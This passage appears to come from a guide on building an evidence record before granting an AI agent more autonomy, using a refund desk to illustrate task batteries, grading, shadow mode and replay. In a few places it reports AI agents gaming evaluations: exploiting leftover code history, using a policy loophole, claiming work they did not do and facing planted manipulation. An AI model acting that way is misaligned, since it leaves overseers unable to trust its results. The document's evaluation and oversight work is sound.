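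A gate can also be impossible to pass because nobody collects the evidence it requires. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes a series of gates for agents that analyse satellite images during disasters. The lowest gate requires a benchmark that reports both an agent's results over repeated attempts and whether it declines to answer when it should. No benchmark reports both, and nine of the twelve that the paper reviews do not test whether agents decline. As a result, no agent, however capable, has formally passed this gate. According to the paper, current evidence supports such agents only in assistive roles, equivalent to the lowest two of the five levels that Feng and colleagues define.

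### What a change of model does to the record

A record is evidence about the system that produced it, including its model. If the model changes, the agent keeps its name and permissions but may behave differently.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores change between versions of a model. The study covered three successive generations of four families of freely available chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, scores moved by 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points in a simulation where nothing had really changed. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's score on one truthfulness test rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

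The audit covers only small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and most of its tests are modified versions of the originals. It also measures answers to short questions rather than an agent's actions, so the size of the change at a refund desk could be quite different. Still, it gives an operator reason to test a new model rather than rely on the old model's score.

#### Discarding the old record

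*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a strict rule for networks in which agents delegate work to each other. If a provider changes the model behind an agent, all earlier evidence about that agent expires and new validation is required. The aim is to catch agents that suddenly become worse while their advertised abilities stay the same.

Replacing a discarded record takes a long time when results arrive slowly. The generations that Fan and colleagues studied appeared about four months apart on average. If the refund desk changed models that often and discarded the record each time, its agent would spend 12 of every 17 weeks or so collecting 59 clean results again. It would never reach 299, which takes 60 weeks, because every gap between generations in the audit was shorter than that. The firm could keep the old model for longer, if the provider still offers it,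 but would then give up any improvements in the newer ones.

#### Keeping the record and watching for decline

*Soei* and AIP instead leave the agent at its level and demote it if its results get worse. This saves time if the new model is at least as good, but AIP's window initially contains only the old model's results. At 5 verdicts a week, a window of 50 takes ten weeks to fill with the new model's results, and until then the agent's permissions are partly based on the results of a model that no longer runs.

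Whether a firm keeps an agent's old record after changing its model should depend on what the agent can do unsupervised. Keeping the record risks little if a person reads every draft before sending it. But if the agent issues payments by itself, a few weeks at the wrong permission level could lose the firm far more money than extra approvals would cost, so the firm should at least restore human approval until it has results from the new model.

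#### Giving old results partial credit

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have worked on a compromise between reusing old evidence in full and throwing it all away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of doing one or the other. Their example is a car with unchanged software that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer, with fewer dangerous combinations of rain, darkness and traffic.

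In this example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and initially 80% confident that the chance of failure in each set of conditions is below 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The method considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with those two statements and takes the most pessimistic result. On that basis, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios.

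An operator cannot simply apply the same exchange rate to an AI agent. The rate depends on the assessor's stated beliefs, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The 90% confidence that conditions are no worse would also be hard to justify for a new model if nearly half of changes make scores worse, as in Fan and colleagues' audit. The operator would need separate evidence that the particular update is an improvement.

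A related approach limits exposure to risk while new evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on staged deployment, in which each period of safe driving supports a stronger prediction about the next. A refund desk could let an agent with a new model make small payments before it regains permission to make larger ones.

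### Newcomers in online reputation systems

New sellers on websites such as eBay also start without a record. Buyers have an additional reason to distrust them, because a new account may belong to someone who cheated people under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to study what happens when anyone can take a new name for free.

In their model, a computer matches players at random in each round, and each player chooses whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. If neither cooperates, both get nothing. Everyone can see the history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has taken a new name.

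Players can sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that they cooperate in their first round while established players sometimes exploit them. A cheat who changes names becomes a newcomer again, and so no longer gains by cheating. Honest newcomers can lose points this way too. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, the average score is about 0.95 points a round instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players and they occasionally make mistakes, no stable pattern of play does significantly better, so distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when players can change names freely.

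Earned autonomy is closer to another scheme they discuss, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they build a reputation. They find this less efficient than dues, because dues pass some value to established players while low stakes waste it. In their model, though, every player can cooperate, and reputation gives them a motive to. An operator uses a record mainly to find out whether an agent is competent, and low stakes limit the damage if it is not, so their result does not mean that operators should trust new agents sooner.

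When a firm updates its agent's model, a different system continues under the old name and inherits its reputation. Friedman and Resnick address the reverse problem on websites, where a person can shed a bad record by returning under a new name. They propose giving each person a single identifier for life within a community. For an agent, the firm would need to attach the record to a particular version of the model, so that a good record does not pass unnoticed to the next version.

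In Gatta and colleagues' model of open markets for AI agents, an agent with an excellent reputation handles more money, so it has more to gain from taking that money and starting again under a new name. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct makes this less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive.

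## How can people run a task battery to build a first record?

A task battery lets staff test a new system before enough live cases have arrived. The refund desk needs about 12 weeks to collect 59 graded results from customers' requests. If staff prepare 60 requests themselves, the agent can answer them in an afternoon, and no customer sees the answers. Staff can also include cases that a restricted agent rarely receives, such as attempted fraud.

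The method has these steps:

1. List the kinds of task that the next autonomy level would allow.
2. Write tasks of each kind, including some that the agent should refuse or pass to a person.
3. Fix the grading criteria and the pass mark.
4. Have a person run the tasks under the agent's current restrictions.
5. Grade the results, preferably with graders who do not know what depends on them.
6. Enter the results in the record, marked as battery results.
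7. Ask the responsible manager for sign-off.

Much of the published advice on these steps comes from developers who test agents to improve them, so some of it needs changing for an operator who is deciding whether to promote an agent.

### Choosing and writing the tasks

Suppose the refund desk's next level would let the agent settle requests for up to $100 by itself, sending both the reply and the payment. The battery has to cover the kinds of requests the agent would get at that level, including many it should not pay. The firm might divide its 60 tasks as follows.

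| Kind of request | Tasks | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods, refund due | 12 | Approve the right amount |
| Late delivery, refund due | 12 | Approve the right amount |
| Refund not due under the policy | 12 | Refuse and cite the right rule |
| Information missing | 8 | Ask the customer for it |
| Over the limit, or suspicious | 10 | Pass to staff |
| Hidden instructions or pressure to break the rules | 6 | Ignore them and follow the policy |

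An agent that approved every request would pass only 24 of these tasks, and one that referred every request to staff would pass only 10. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends balancing tasks in this way. Anthropic learned from its work on web search that testing only whether a model searches when it should may produce a model that searches for almost everything.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence of whether an agent knows when to stop. *Trust Before Autonomy* reports that, on one benchmark for agents that analyse maps, the most accurate model on solvable tasks declined the fewest unsolvable ones. It suggests making ordinary tasks unanswerable, for example by showing the agent a disaster area covered by cloud. At the refund desk, staff could remove the photograph or the order number from a normal request.

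A battery should test each limit with tasks on both sides of it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes software that writes at least two tests for every regulation, one where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, such as the $10,000 threshold for reporting a bank transaction in the United States, the software adds cases just above and just below it. People can also write these cases by hand. To test the refund desk's $100 limit, the battery should include claims for $99, $100 and $101.

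Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks, drawn from real failures, the support queue and the checks that staff already make by hand. Small batteries are enough at that stage because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A promotion needs more tasks, since 20 successes in 20 tasks support a success rate of only 86%. Staff should also vary the products and complaints, because near-identical tasks provide less evidence.

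Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The refund desk can check this by having a second clerk answer each request without seeing the first clerk's answer. If the clerks disagree, the policy or the task is unclear, and the agent could fail without doing anything wrong. Each task also needs a reference answer that meets all the criteria, which proves that the task has a solution.

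### Fixing the criteria and the pass mark

People often can't say exactly what a good result looks like until they have seen some. A guide from Continue, which makes coding agents, therefore begins with a stage in which people start each task themselves, review the output carefully and write down what "good" means. They move on once they can describe the expected output in plain language and understand the failures. The guide sets no fixed tasks or pass mark, but the refund desk could use this approach on ten practice requests that don't count towards the score.

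For the 60 scored tasks, the criteria might be that the agent makes the right decision, states the right amount, cites the right rule and reveals nothing about other customers. A task passes only if the answer meets all four. Anthropic favours partial credit, so that an agent that identifies the problem but fails to complete the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. This helps developers see progress. When deciding on a promotion, however, staff should note partial successes but not count them as passes, because a customer who doesn't get the refund hasn't received the service.

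Criteria should generally test the result rather than the steps taken to reach it. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript, where the agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. It also found that tests requiring specific steps in a set order tend to fail agents that reach a correct result another way. Some steps still matter in themselves. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund test, an agent that didn't verify the customer's identity would fail even if the customer was genuine.

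The firm must also choose the pass mark before it sees any scores. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, recommends writing down the thresholds for the next level before the agent starts work at the current one. In its example, the thresholds are an error rate below 0.5% on operations that change data and a human override rate below 3%, over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. A battery of 60 tasks is too small to show an error rate that low. If the refund desk wants evidence for a success rate of 95%, its pass mark is 60 out of 60. To allow one failure, it has to write 93 tasks at the outset.

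### Running the tasks under current restrictions

A staff member enters each request through the channel that customers use. The agent has the same model, instructions and tools as in live work, so that the results are evidence about the system that will do that work. It drafts its answer as usual, but nobody sends it.

This shows whether the agent makes good decisions but not whether it can make a payment correctly, since it has no permission to pay anyone. The firm can partly test payments with a test copy of the order system and a dummy payment tool, which records payments without moving money. Staff then check whether the copy shows one refund of the right amount. The firm should label these results separately, because the agent produced them with a tool it doesn't yet have in live work.

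Neither arrangement is safe unless the firm separates the battery from its real systems. If the test agent still holds the password for the live payment service, a task about a fictional customer could send real money to whoever owns the account number in the example. An email to an address that staff invented might reach a real person. The person who runs the battery should use separate passwords, block outgoing messages and payments, and confirm with a practice task that the blocks work. Telling the agent that this is only a test is not enough, because it might ignore the instruction or connect to the wrong system by mistake.

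#### Starting each task afresh

Each task should start from a clean copy of the system. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its Claude model gain an unfair advantage by examining the code-change history left from previous attempts. A refund agent could likewise find earlier answers in a shared folder. If the agent stores staff corrections for later use, staff must also remove any left from previous runs of the battery.

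Each task should also start in a new conversation. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents behave more safely after a few ordinary tasks in the same conversation, and recommends running five to ten before users arrive. "Cold start" in the paper means the beginning of a session, not a shortage of evidence. If the refund desk ran all 60 tasks in one conversation, the early refunds might make the agent more cautious when it reached the attempted frauds. Real customers would normally meet it at the start of a conversation, when it may be less safe. The paper did not study task batteries, but separate conversations avoid this problem and take almost no extra work.

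#### Running a task more than once

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has a 42% chance of passing the same task three times in a row. *Trust Before Autonomy* recommends five attempts at each task.

Running each task several times shows the firm how consistent the agent is, but it adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests, because results from the same task are not independent. Sixty tasks run five times each produce 300 results but cover only 60 different requests. The refund desk might repeat only the 16 tasks that involve suspicious requests, excessive amounts or attempts to manipulate the agent. Running each of those four more times, at 9 minutes per run including grading, would take about 10 hours.

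### Grading without knowing the stakes

A grader who knows that one more failure will block an agent's promotion may mark a borderline answer generously, especially if a colleague has spent months on the agent. The firm can reduce this risk by not telling graders the pass mark, the running score or the purpose of the exercise. It can also mix in clerks' replies to the same requests, with the names removed. The grader then doesn't know which replies came from the agent, and the firm learns how its staff score on the battery.

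A second person should grade some of the answers independently. If the two graders disagree on 3 out of 20 answers, the criteria are too vague for a pass mark of 60 out of 60 to mean much. The graders should settle each disagreement by rewriting the criterion and regrading every answer with it, including those that had already passed.

AI models can grade faster and more cheaply than people. Anthropic recommends that developers calibrate such graders against human experts, allow them to answer "Unknown", and have them judge each criterion separately. For a battery of 60, people would have to grade many of the answers anyway to check an AI grader properly, so the refund desk would save little by using one. It would save more if the firm expects to repeat the battery often.

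### Faults in tasks and graders

A low score may result from flaws in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it didn't match "96.124991…", unclear instructions, and tasks with random elements that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after the researcher made corrections and the model was run with less restrictive software around it. The account doesn't show how much of the increase came from the new software.

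Some faults in tasks give the wrong agents higher scores. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that several of its tasks asked agents to reach a stated score but passed them only if they exceeded it. Agents that followed the instructions exactly failed, and some that ignored the stated goal did better.

Reviewers can also disagree with a grader's verdict because they define success differently. In a simulated airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. A firm might not count it as a success if an agent used a gap in the refund policy to pay customers more than the firm intended. The refund desk should decide whether such cases count as success when it writes the criteria, before it knows which decision would help the agent pass.

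#### Passes that do not hold up

People tend to investigate failures and accept passes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined the passes. They applied four checks to results from two benchmarks:

- The benchmark's own grader gives the same verdict when someone runs it again on the saved output.
- The agent reached its answer through work that appears in its log, rather than copying or inventing it.
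- The agent's final message does not make a false claim about what it did.
- The score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

On 108 long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks did not stay in one band. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met the conditions, and unstable results were the main reason the others did not.

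These figures do not mean that most of the passes were wrong, because Sediqin and colleagues reject a pass if they cannot rerun its grader, and AI models help to label some of the evidence. The tasks are also much longer than a refund request. But the checks are practical for a small battery. Staff can read the full log of every suspiciously good answer and of a random sample of the others, looking for signs that the agent found the reference answer or skipped a required step.

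#### Separating set-up faults from real failures

If an agent fails a task because an order is missing from the test database, staff should repair the database and run the task again. If the agent misread the policy, they should count the failure. Many cases are less clear, and a firm that wants the agent to pass has a reason to blame the test set-up.

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures come from bugs or from habits that a developer could easily correct for all tasks, such as giving up early or waiting for an approval that isn't needed. "Real" failures, such as poor reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that may cause other problems, such as making an agent check its work so carefully that it runs out of time. METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures or count them as successes. It calls its recommendations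 informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published them.

METR is this generous because it wants to know how dangerous a model could become after modest improvements, so underestimating the model is the worse mistake. An operator deciding whether to promote a model would do more harm by overestimating it. A refund agent that gives up early in the battery will also give up early with customers, even if the habit would be easy to correct.

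In METR's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o on 77 tasks, trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. Its staff corrected one common mistake by hand in 10 failed runs, and 4 of those runs then succeeded. METR had already excluded runs that broke for reasons unrelated to the agent, which were under 3% of the total. An operator who excused every spurious failure would therefore have ignored about half of these mistakes, even though the agent made all of them.

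The refund desk can use a simpler rule. It repeats a failed task only if the task, the grader or the test system was at fault, and it also repeats any passes the same fault could have affected. Someone outside the project approves each repeat and records the reason. Every other failure counts. Staff can still correct the agent afterwards, but they must then test it on new tasks, because they may have adjusted it to fit the old ones.

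### What 60, 59 or 57 passes would justify

The times in this table are invented, but they show where the work lies.

| Work | Minutes per task | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write 60 tasks with reference answers | 15 | 15 |
| A second clerk answers each task independently | 5 | 5 |
| Write and run 10 practice tasks | 24 | 4 |
| Run the 60 tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Grade the answers | 6 | 6 |
| A second person grades 20 of them | 6 | 2 |
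| Read the failures, summarise the results and decide | – | 2 |
| Total | | 37 |

Two people working half-time could finish the battery within a week. Grading 60 live drafts would take only 6 hours, but the firm would have to wait 12 weeks for them. The battery therefore takes about 31 more hours of work but produces a record about 11 weeks sooner. If the agent's model changes, the firm can reuse the tasks and repeat only the last four pieces of work, which takes 13 hours, as long as nobody has used the tasks to adjust the agent.

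The next table gives the success rate that each score supports with 95% confidence, and the chance that agents of known quality would score at least as high. These figures apply only if the tasks are independent and resemble the requests the agent would receive.

| Passes out of 60 | Success rate supported | Chance for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time | Chance for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time |
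|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 59 | 92% | 88% | 1.4% |
| 57 | 88% | Over 99% | 14% |

With 60 passes, the agent meets the pass mark and the head of customer service can consider the promotion. The 95% figure applies to the whole battery. The agent resisted all 6 attempts to manipulate it, but 6 passes support a success rate of only 61% against such attempts. The head might therefore let the agent make payments of up to $100 but still require a person to approve any payment to a new bank account.

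An agent that passes 59 of 60 tasks fails the test. The firm cannot then add 33 tasks to reach a total of 93, because this would give an inadequate agent a second chance to pass. The type of failure also matters. If the agent offered $45 instead of $54, the firm may only need to correct how the agent reads invoices and test it again. If the agent paid a fraudster, the firm should not give it payment rights until someone has found the cause, even if the pass mark had allowed one failure.

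With 57 passes out of 60, the agent might fail on one request in eight, which is too often for unsupervised payments. Staff may still learn from the three failures. If all three concern late deliveries, the agent passed 9 of those 12 tasks and all 48 others, so staff know to examine how it handles late deliveries.

A battery score of 59 or 57 could still justify a smaller change. The firm could let the agent draft replies to all 40 weekly requests while a person continues to send them. This would raise the number of graded results from 5 to 20 a week, which would help supply the live evidence the agent lacks.

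#### Entering the results in the record

Each battery result needs a label that separates it from live work and a record of the agent's version, the date, the task and the grader. Tuan and Sanyal propose a signed certificate that becomes invalid if the agent's code, model or the rules behind the tests change. A small firm can apply the same rule with a spreadsheet.

The label keeps good battery results from hiding poor live work. Suppose the agent passes all 60 battery tasks and staff then correct 6 of its next 20 live drafts. The live correction rate is 30%, but pooling all 80 results would give 7.5%, below the desk's limit of 10%. The firm should calculate the two rates separately and use only live results to decide on demotion.

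The head of customer service should see the score for each kind of task, every failure, every repeated task and why it was repeated, and the agent's live record so far. The head can then approve the new level, approve part of it, ask for another battery with new tasks, or leave the agent at its current level. Whoever wrote the tasks should not decide on the promotion.

### Accounts of first records in practice

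The hackathon project *Earned Autonomy* followed much of this method with a support agent, but an AI model did the grading. Its builder staged a "clean day" of seven ordinary tickets about refunds, plan changes and billing. The four refund conversations passed on all 12 of their scores. A second AI agent then proposed moving refunds from detailed human review to one-click approval, and a person agreed.

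The builder then tried to make the agent fail. Four rounds of increasingly hostile messages didn't work, because the agent handed each one to a person. It failed only after the builder replaced its model with a weaker one and submitted confusing tickets, such as a request to refund both halves of a double charge when only one was a mistake. The software demoted the agent and added the failed cases to its permanent tests. This demonstration used invented customers, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that four good conversations justify a promotion.

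In a Utah pilot, an AI system renews prescriptions for real patients, and physicians grade its first decisions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company Doctronic told state regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which the company had reviewed itself. For the pilot, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication, and the system then handles that class without them. If all 250 were correct, they would support a success rate of about 98.8% for that class. The plan, as Becker's Hospital Review describes it, doesn't specify how many of the 250 renewals the physicians must agree with.

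TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The office in charge replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

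The 99.2% figure is for treatment plans in urgent care and the 91% figure is for decisions to renew a prescription, so the drop does not show that the system became worse. The first step of the method matters because the 500 cases tested a different task from the one the pilot would allow. The pilot also graded referrals separately, and an operator who counted only the approved renewals would have missed that almost a third of referrals were unnecessary.

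| | Tasks | Graders | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Earned Autonomy* | Staged refund tickets | An AI model | 12 of 12 scores | A person approved a promotion |
| Doctronic's own review | 500 urgent care cases | The company | 99.2% agreement with physicians | Utah went ahead with a supervised pilot |
| Utah pilot | Live prescription renewals | Physicians | 91% agreement on recommended renewals | Physicians kept reviewing every recommendation |

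These accounts support parts of the method, but none combines a fixed battery, human graders and a resulting promotion. The first had no human graders, and the Utah pilot used patients' requests as they arrived rather than a fixed set of tasks.

### How automated tests differ

Several designs run and grade predefined tests automatically. AWS uses its release tests mainly to stop bad versions of an agent. The test cases have known answers, and a version that passes becomes the fallback if a later version fails.

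After release, the AWS design also mixes invented cases into a small share of the agent's live traffic. Software checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones. These hidden cases can reveal a decline that a battery run before deployment would miss. Checking for a fixed order may cause false alarms, for the reason Anthropic gives, but checking for forbidden tools does not have this problem.

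Tuan and Sanyal generate tests from an ontology, which is a structured description of an industry's concepts, rules and limits. Their proposed gate would deploy an agent that passes at least 95% of the tests, send one that passes between 80% and 95% to a person for review, and block any that scores lower. Higher autonomy levels need more tests and a higher pass rate. With 30 tests, the number in their pilot, an agent could fail one and still be deployed, although 29 passes out of 30 only support a true success rate of at least about 85%.

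The pilot compared four ways of having a language model write tests for financial and healthcare agents. Tests from the ontology covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements on average, compared with 41% for tests from a simple prompt and 33.1% for tests based on invented user types. Only the ontology's advantage over invented user types remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ontology tests detected 40% of the faults deliberately added to agents, the lowest share of the four methods.

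AI models made all of these judgements, and Tuan and Sanyal leave a comparison with human graders to future work. Their standard requires the tests to cover 95% of the applicable rules, about twice what the best method achieved. An agent could pass every test in such a suite and still break a rule that no test covers.

They also describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. They credit their simulation gate with finding the fault, but elsewhere call the gate a proposed design, so it is unclear what software the bank used. A clerk who knew Vietnamese could have included accented names in a battery written by hand.

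*Soei* proposes a "golden" set of coding tasks from real work, with hidden tests that check whether the agent succeeded. An agent would gain a level of autonomy for a class of tasks when its scores met that level's requirements. For one of the higher levels, independent checks would have to support at least 95% of the agent's claims to have finished a task. In 45 real sessions from one developer, the figure was 42.2%. The golden set does not exist yet, and the prototype records only that a check took place, not whether the work passed, so these scores cannot yet justify a promotion.

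### Should test results count towards a promotion?

Published schemes disagree about how much autonomy test results should earn an agent. Soei and the hackathon project promote agents on test results, and Tuan and Sanyal would let an agent start at whatever level its tests support. The training course for Apache Magpie, an open-source project, presents such tests as the evidence that a skill can run with less supervision. AWS starts every agent at the lowest tier, whatever its test results. *Trust Before Autonomy* requires an agent to pass improved benchmarks to clear the first gate, but requires evidence from live events for the higher ones.

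Counting test results toward the record is most justified when live evidence is scarce or dangerous to collect. A refund desk might wait years for enough real frauds to judge its agent, and each one that succeeded would cost money. Staff can write ten test frauds in a morning, and they know the right answer to each in advance, which a clerk reviewing a live request may not.

A battery score may overstate an agent's ability because the firm chooses the tasks, and may choose ones that its agent handles well. Developers may also have used similar cases to improve the agent. Live requests come from customers whom neither group controls, and they include problems that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match how people really use an agent. The firm therefore has to check whether a battery score predicts live performance.

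AWS's rule is also easier to follow in some settings than in others. Its window contains 50 actions, which a busy agent that reads and lists information could complete within an hour. At the refund desk, 50 graded results take ten weeks. A firm can ignore test results if it has plenty of harmless work for its agent, but if it has little such work, ignoring them may mean it never promotes the agent.

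The choice can also depend on what the promotion allows. The refund desk could accept a battery result alone for a promotion that leaves a person in charge of every reply, such as drafting for all 40 requests. Before letting the system make payments, it could require both a full pass on the battery and a window of 20 live drafts within the correction limit. At 20 graded drafts a week, that window takes one week to fill.

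## What other evidence can a new system use?

A task battery is quick to run, but the firm writes the tasks, so they cover only problems that someone anticipated. Real cases can include problems that no one did. A new agent can draw on real cases by making proposals on live requests, working through past ones, inheriting part of an earlier version's record, or taking real actions within tight limits.

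### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the refund desk's staff settle all 40 weekly requests as usual, without seeing what the agent proposes. The agent records its own decision on each request, and staff grade those decisions afterwards. AIP's Observer level is a version of shadow mode.

Since no proposal takes effect, the firm has little reason to limit the agent to a quarter of the requests. Grading all 40 proposals each week takes 4 hours and gives the firm 59 results in under two weeks.

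The clerk's decision is convenient to compare against, but it isn't always right. If the agent and the clerk are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only about 90% of requests. A firm that blamed the agent for every disagreement would estimate the agent's error rate at about twice its true value. A second clerk should settle disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. That clerk should also check some of the agreements, because the agent and the first clerk may both be following an outdated rule.

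Hiding the proposals also prevents staff from approving them carelessly. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan because it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing.

#### A silent trial in a hospital

Medical researchers call this method a silent trial. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one in *The silent trial*, for a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model scored 0.90 on a fifth of the original images, which they had kept out of training. The score measures how well the model separated infants who needed surgery from those who didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

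From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model in a silent trial, on new patients whose doctors could not see its predictions. Its score fell to 0.50, and it classified all 523 kidneys as needing surgery. The main cause was a change in file format, from JPEG for the original images to PNG for the new ones. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger on average, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected made almost no difference. After retraining, the model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

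The model had done well on past cases, and the fault appeared only when it was run on the hospital's current data. No patient's treatment depended on the model. It classifies images and takes no actions, but an agent that reads customers' photographs could fail in the same way.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials in hospitals, and large differences in how researchers run them and measure success. An operator who receives a good result from someone else's shadow mode should therefore ask who graded it and against what standard.

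#### What happens after a proposal

Shadow mode does not show the effects of an agent's proposals, because nobody carries them out. This is a particular problem in longer conversations. Suppose the agent would ask a customer for a photograph, but the clerk pays immediately. The customer never sees the agent's question or replies to it, so staff can grade the agent's first step but not how it would have handled the rest of the conversation.

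### Replay of past cases

Replay means running the agent on old requests and comparing its decisions with what staff did. The refund desk gets 40 requests a week, so it has about 2,000 from the past year, which the agent could process overnight. Grading 300 of them takes 30 hours, but software can find the cases where the agent and the clerk chose different amounts so that staff look at those first.

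The hard part is recreating what the agent would have known. If it can see today's order database, it may find that the firm refunded the customer in March and copy the answer. The firm also needs the refund policy as it stood at the time. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays individual decisions by language agents, requires a snapshot that reproduces the environment exactly, including details the agent cannot see, such as internal counters in its tools and the version of the index it searches.

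In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of systems that help run online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) rate replay above benchmarks because its cases come from real incidents. They add that replay still has the benefit of hindsight, and that historical data over-represent the problems people detected and documented. At the refund desk, a fraud that nobody noticed is recorded as a correct refund, so an agent that refused to pay it would be marked wrong.

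Past records also don't show how people would respond to the agent's decisions. If the agent refuses a refund that a clerk paid, the file does not show whether the customer would have complained. Fraudsters may also change their methods once they learn that an agent now decides. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, the idea that patterns observed under one policy may not hold after the policy changes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the critique applies most strongly when the agent's own policy helps generate the data.

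#### Adding chance to past decisions

Past data can be more useful for judging an alternative if people sometimes chose it at random. Suppose staff normally ask for a photograph but pay one in ten small claims, picked at random, without asking for one. The firm can then count each of those claims as ten when it estimates what would happen if it never asked. But if the desk handles 20 small claims a week, it would gain only two such cases in that time.

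*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses randomised data of this kind to estimate when it helps to intervene in an agent's work, for instance by reviewing its use of a tool. On a simulated retail-service benchmark, the estimates matched those from running each policy many times and took much less computation. The method needs data that already contains random choices, so it cannot use an ordinary archive of refunds, in which clerks used their judgement.

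### A record inherited from an earlier version

When a firm replaces an agent's model, it can give the new version partial credit for the old version's results, and a Beta distribution makes the amount explicit. Suppose the old version handled 60 drafts without a correction, and the firm decides to count them as 20 successes for the new version. The new version then starts at Beta(21, 1) instead of Beta(1, 1).

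The next table compares this with no credit and full credit. The third column gives the number of new results, all correct, needed to reach a 95% probability that the true success rate is above 95%. The last column gives the estimated success rate if the new version turns out worse and gets only 15 of its first 20 drafts right.

| Credit for the 60 old results | Starting distribution | New clean results needed | Estimate after 15 of 20 correct |
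|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 58 | 73% |
| 20 | Beta(21, 1) | 38 | 86% |
| 60 | Beta(61, 1) | 0 | 93% |

At 5 graded drafts a week, credit for 20 results saves the firm four weeks. But the credit also hides part of the decline. With full credit, a version that fails a quarter of the time still appears to succeed 93% of the time. The firm can limit this by using the credit only for promotion and basing demotion entirely on the new version's results.

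No formula gives the figure of 20, but the firm could support it by running both versions on the same past requests. If the new version matches or beats the old one on nearly all of them, some credit is reasonable. Without such a comparison, the firm should give no credit, since new models often score worse than old ones.

A record from another deployment should be given even less weight. A vendor's agent may have done well at a firm with simpler products, a more generous refund policy or less careful graders, and the vendor may mention only its most successful customers. Sato recommends keeping separate records for different kinds of work even within one organisation, because an agent that scores well may still perform badly in an unfamiliar setting. Zhao and colleagues advise returning a system to shadow mode when its tools or data change substantially, until replay and limited live use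 have re-established the evidence.

### Real actions with a limited loss

An agent can also earn a record by doing work in which its mistakes are cheap. The refund desk might let it pay claims of up to $20 by itself, with at most 10 payments a week. If every payment is wrong, the firm loses:

10 payments × $20 = $200 a week

If 1 payment in 10 is wrong, the firm loses an average of $20 a week. In return, it gets up to 10 real outcomes a week, so collecting 59 takes about six weeks. These outcomes show whether the money reaches the right account, whether the customer contacts the firm again and whether staff later find that the claim was false.

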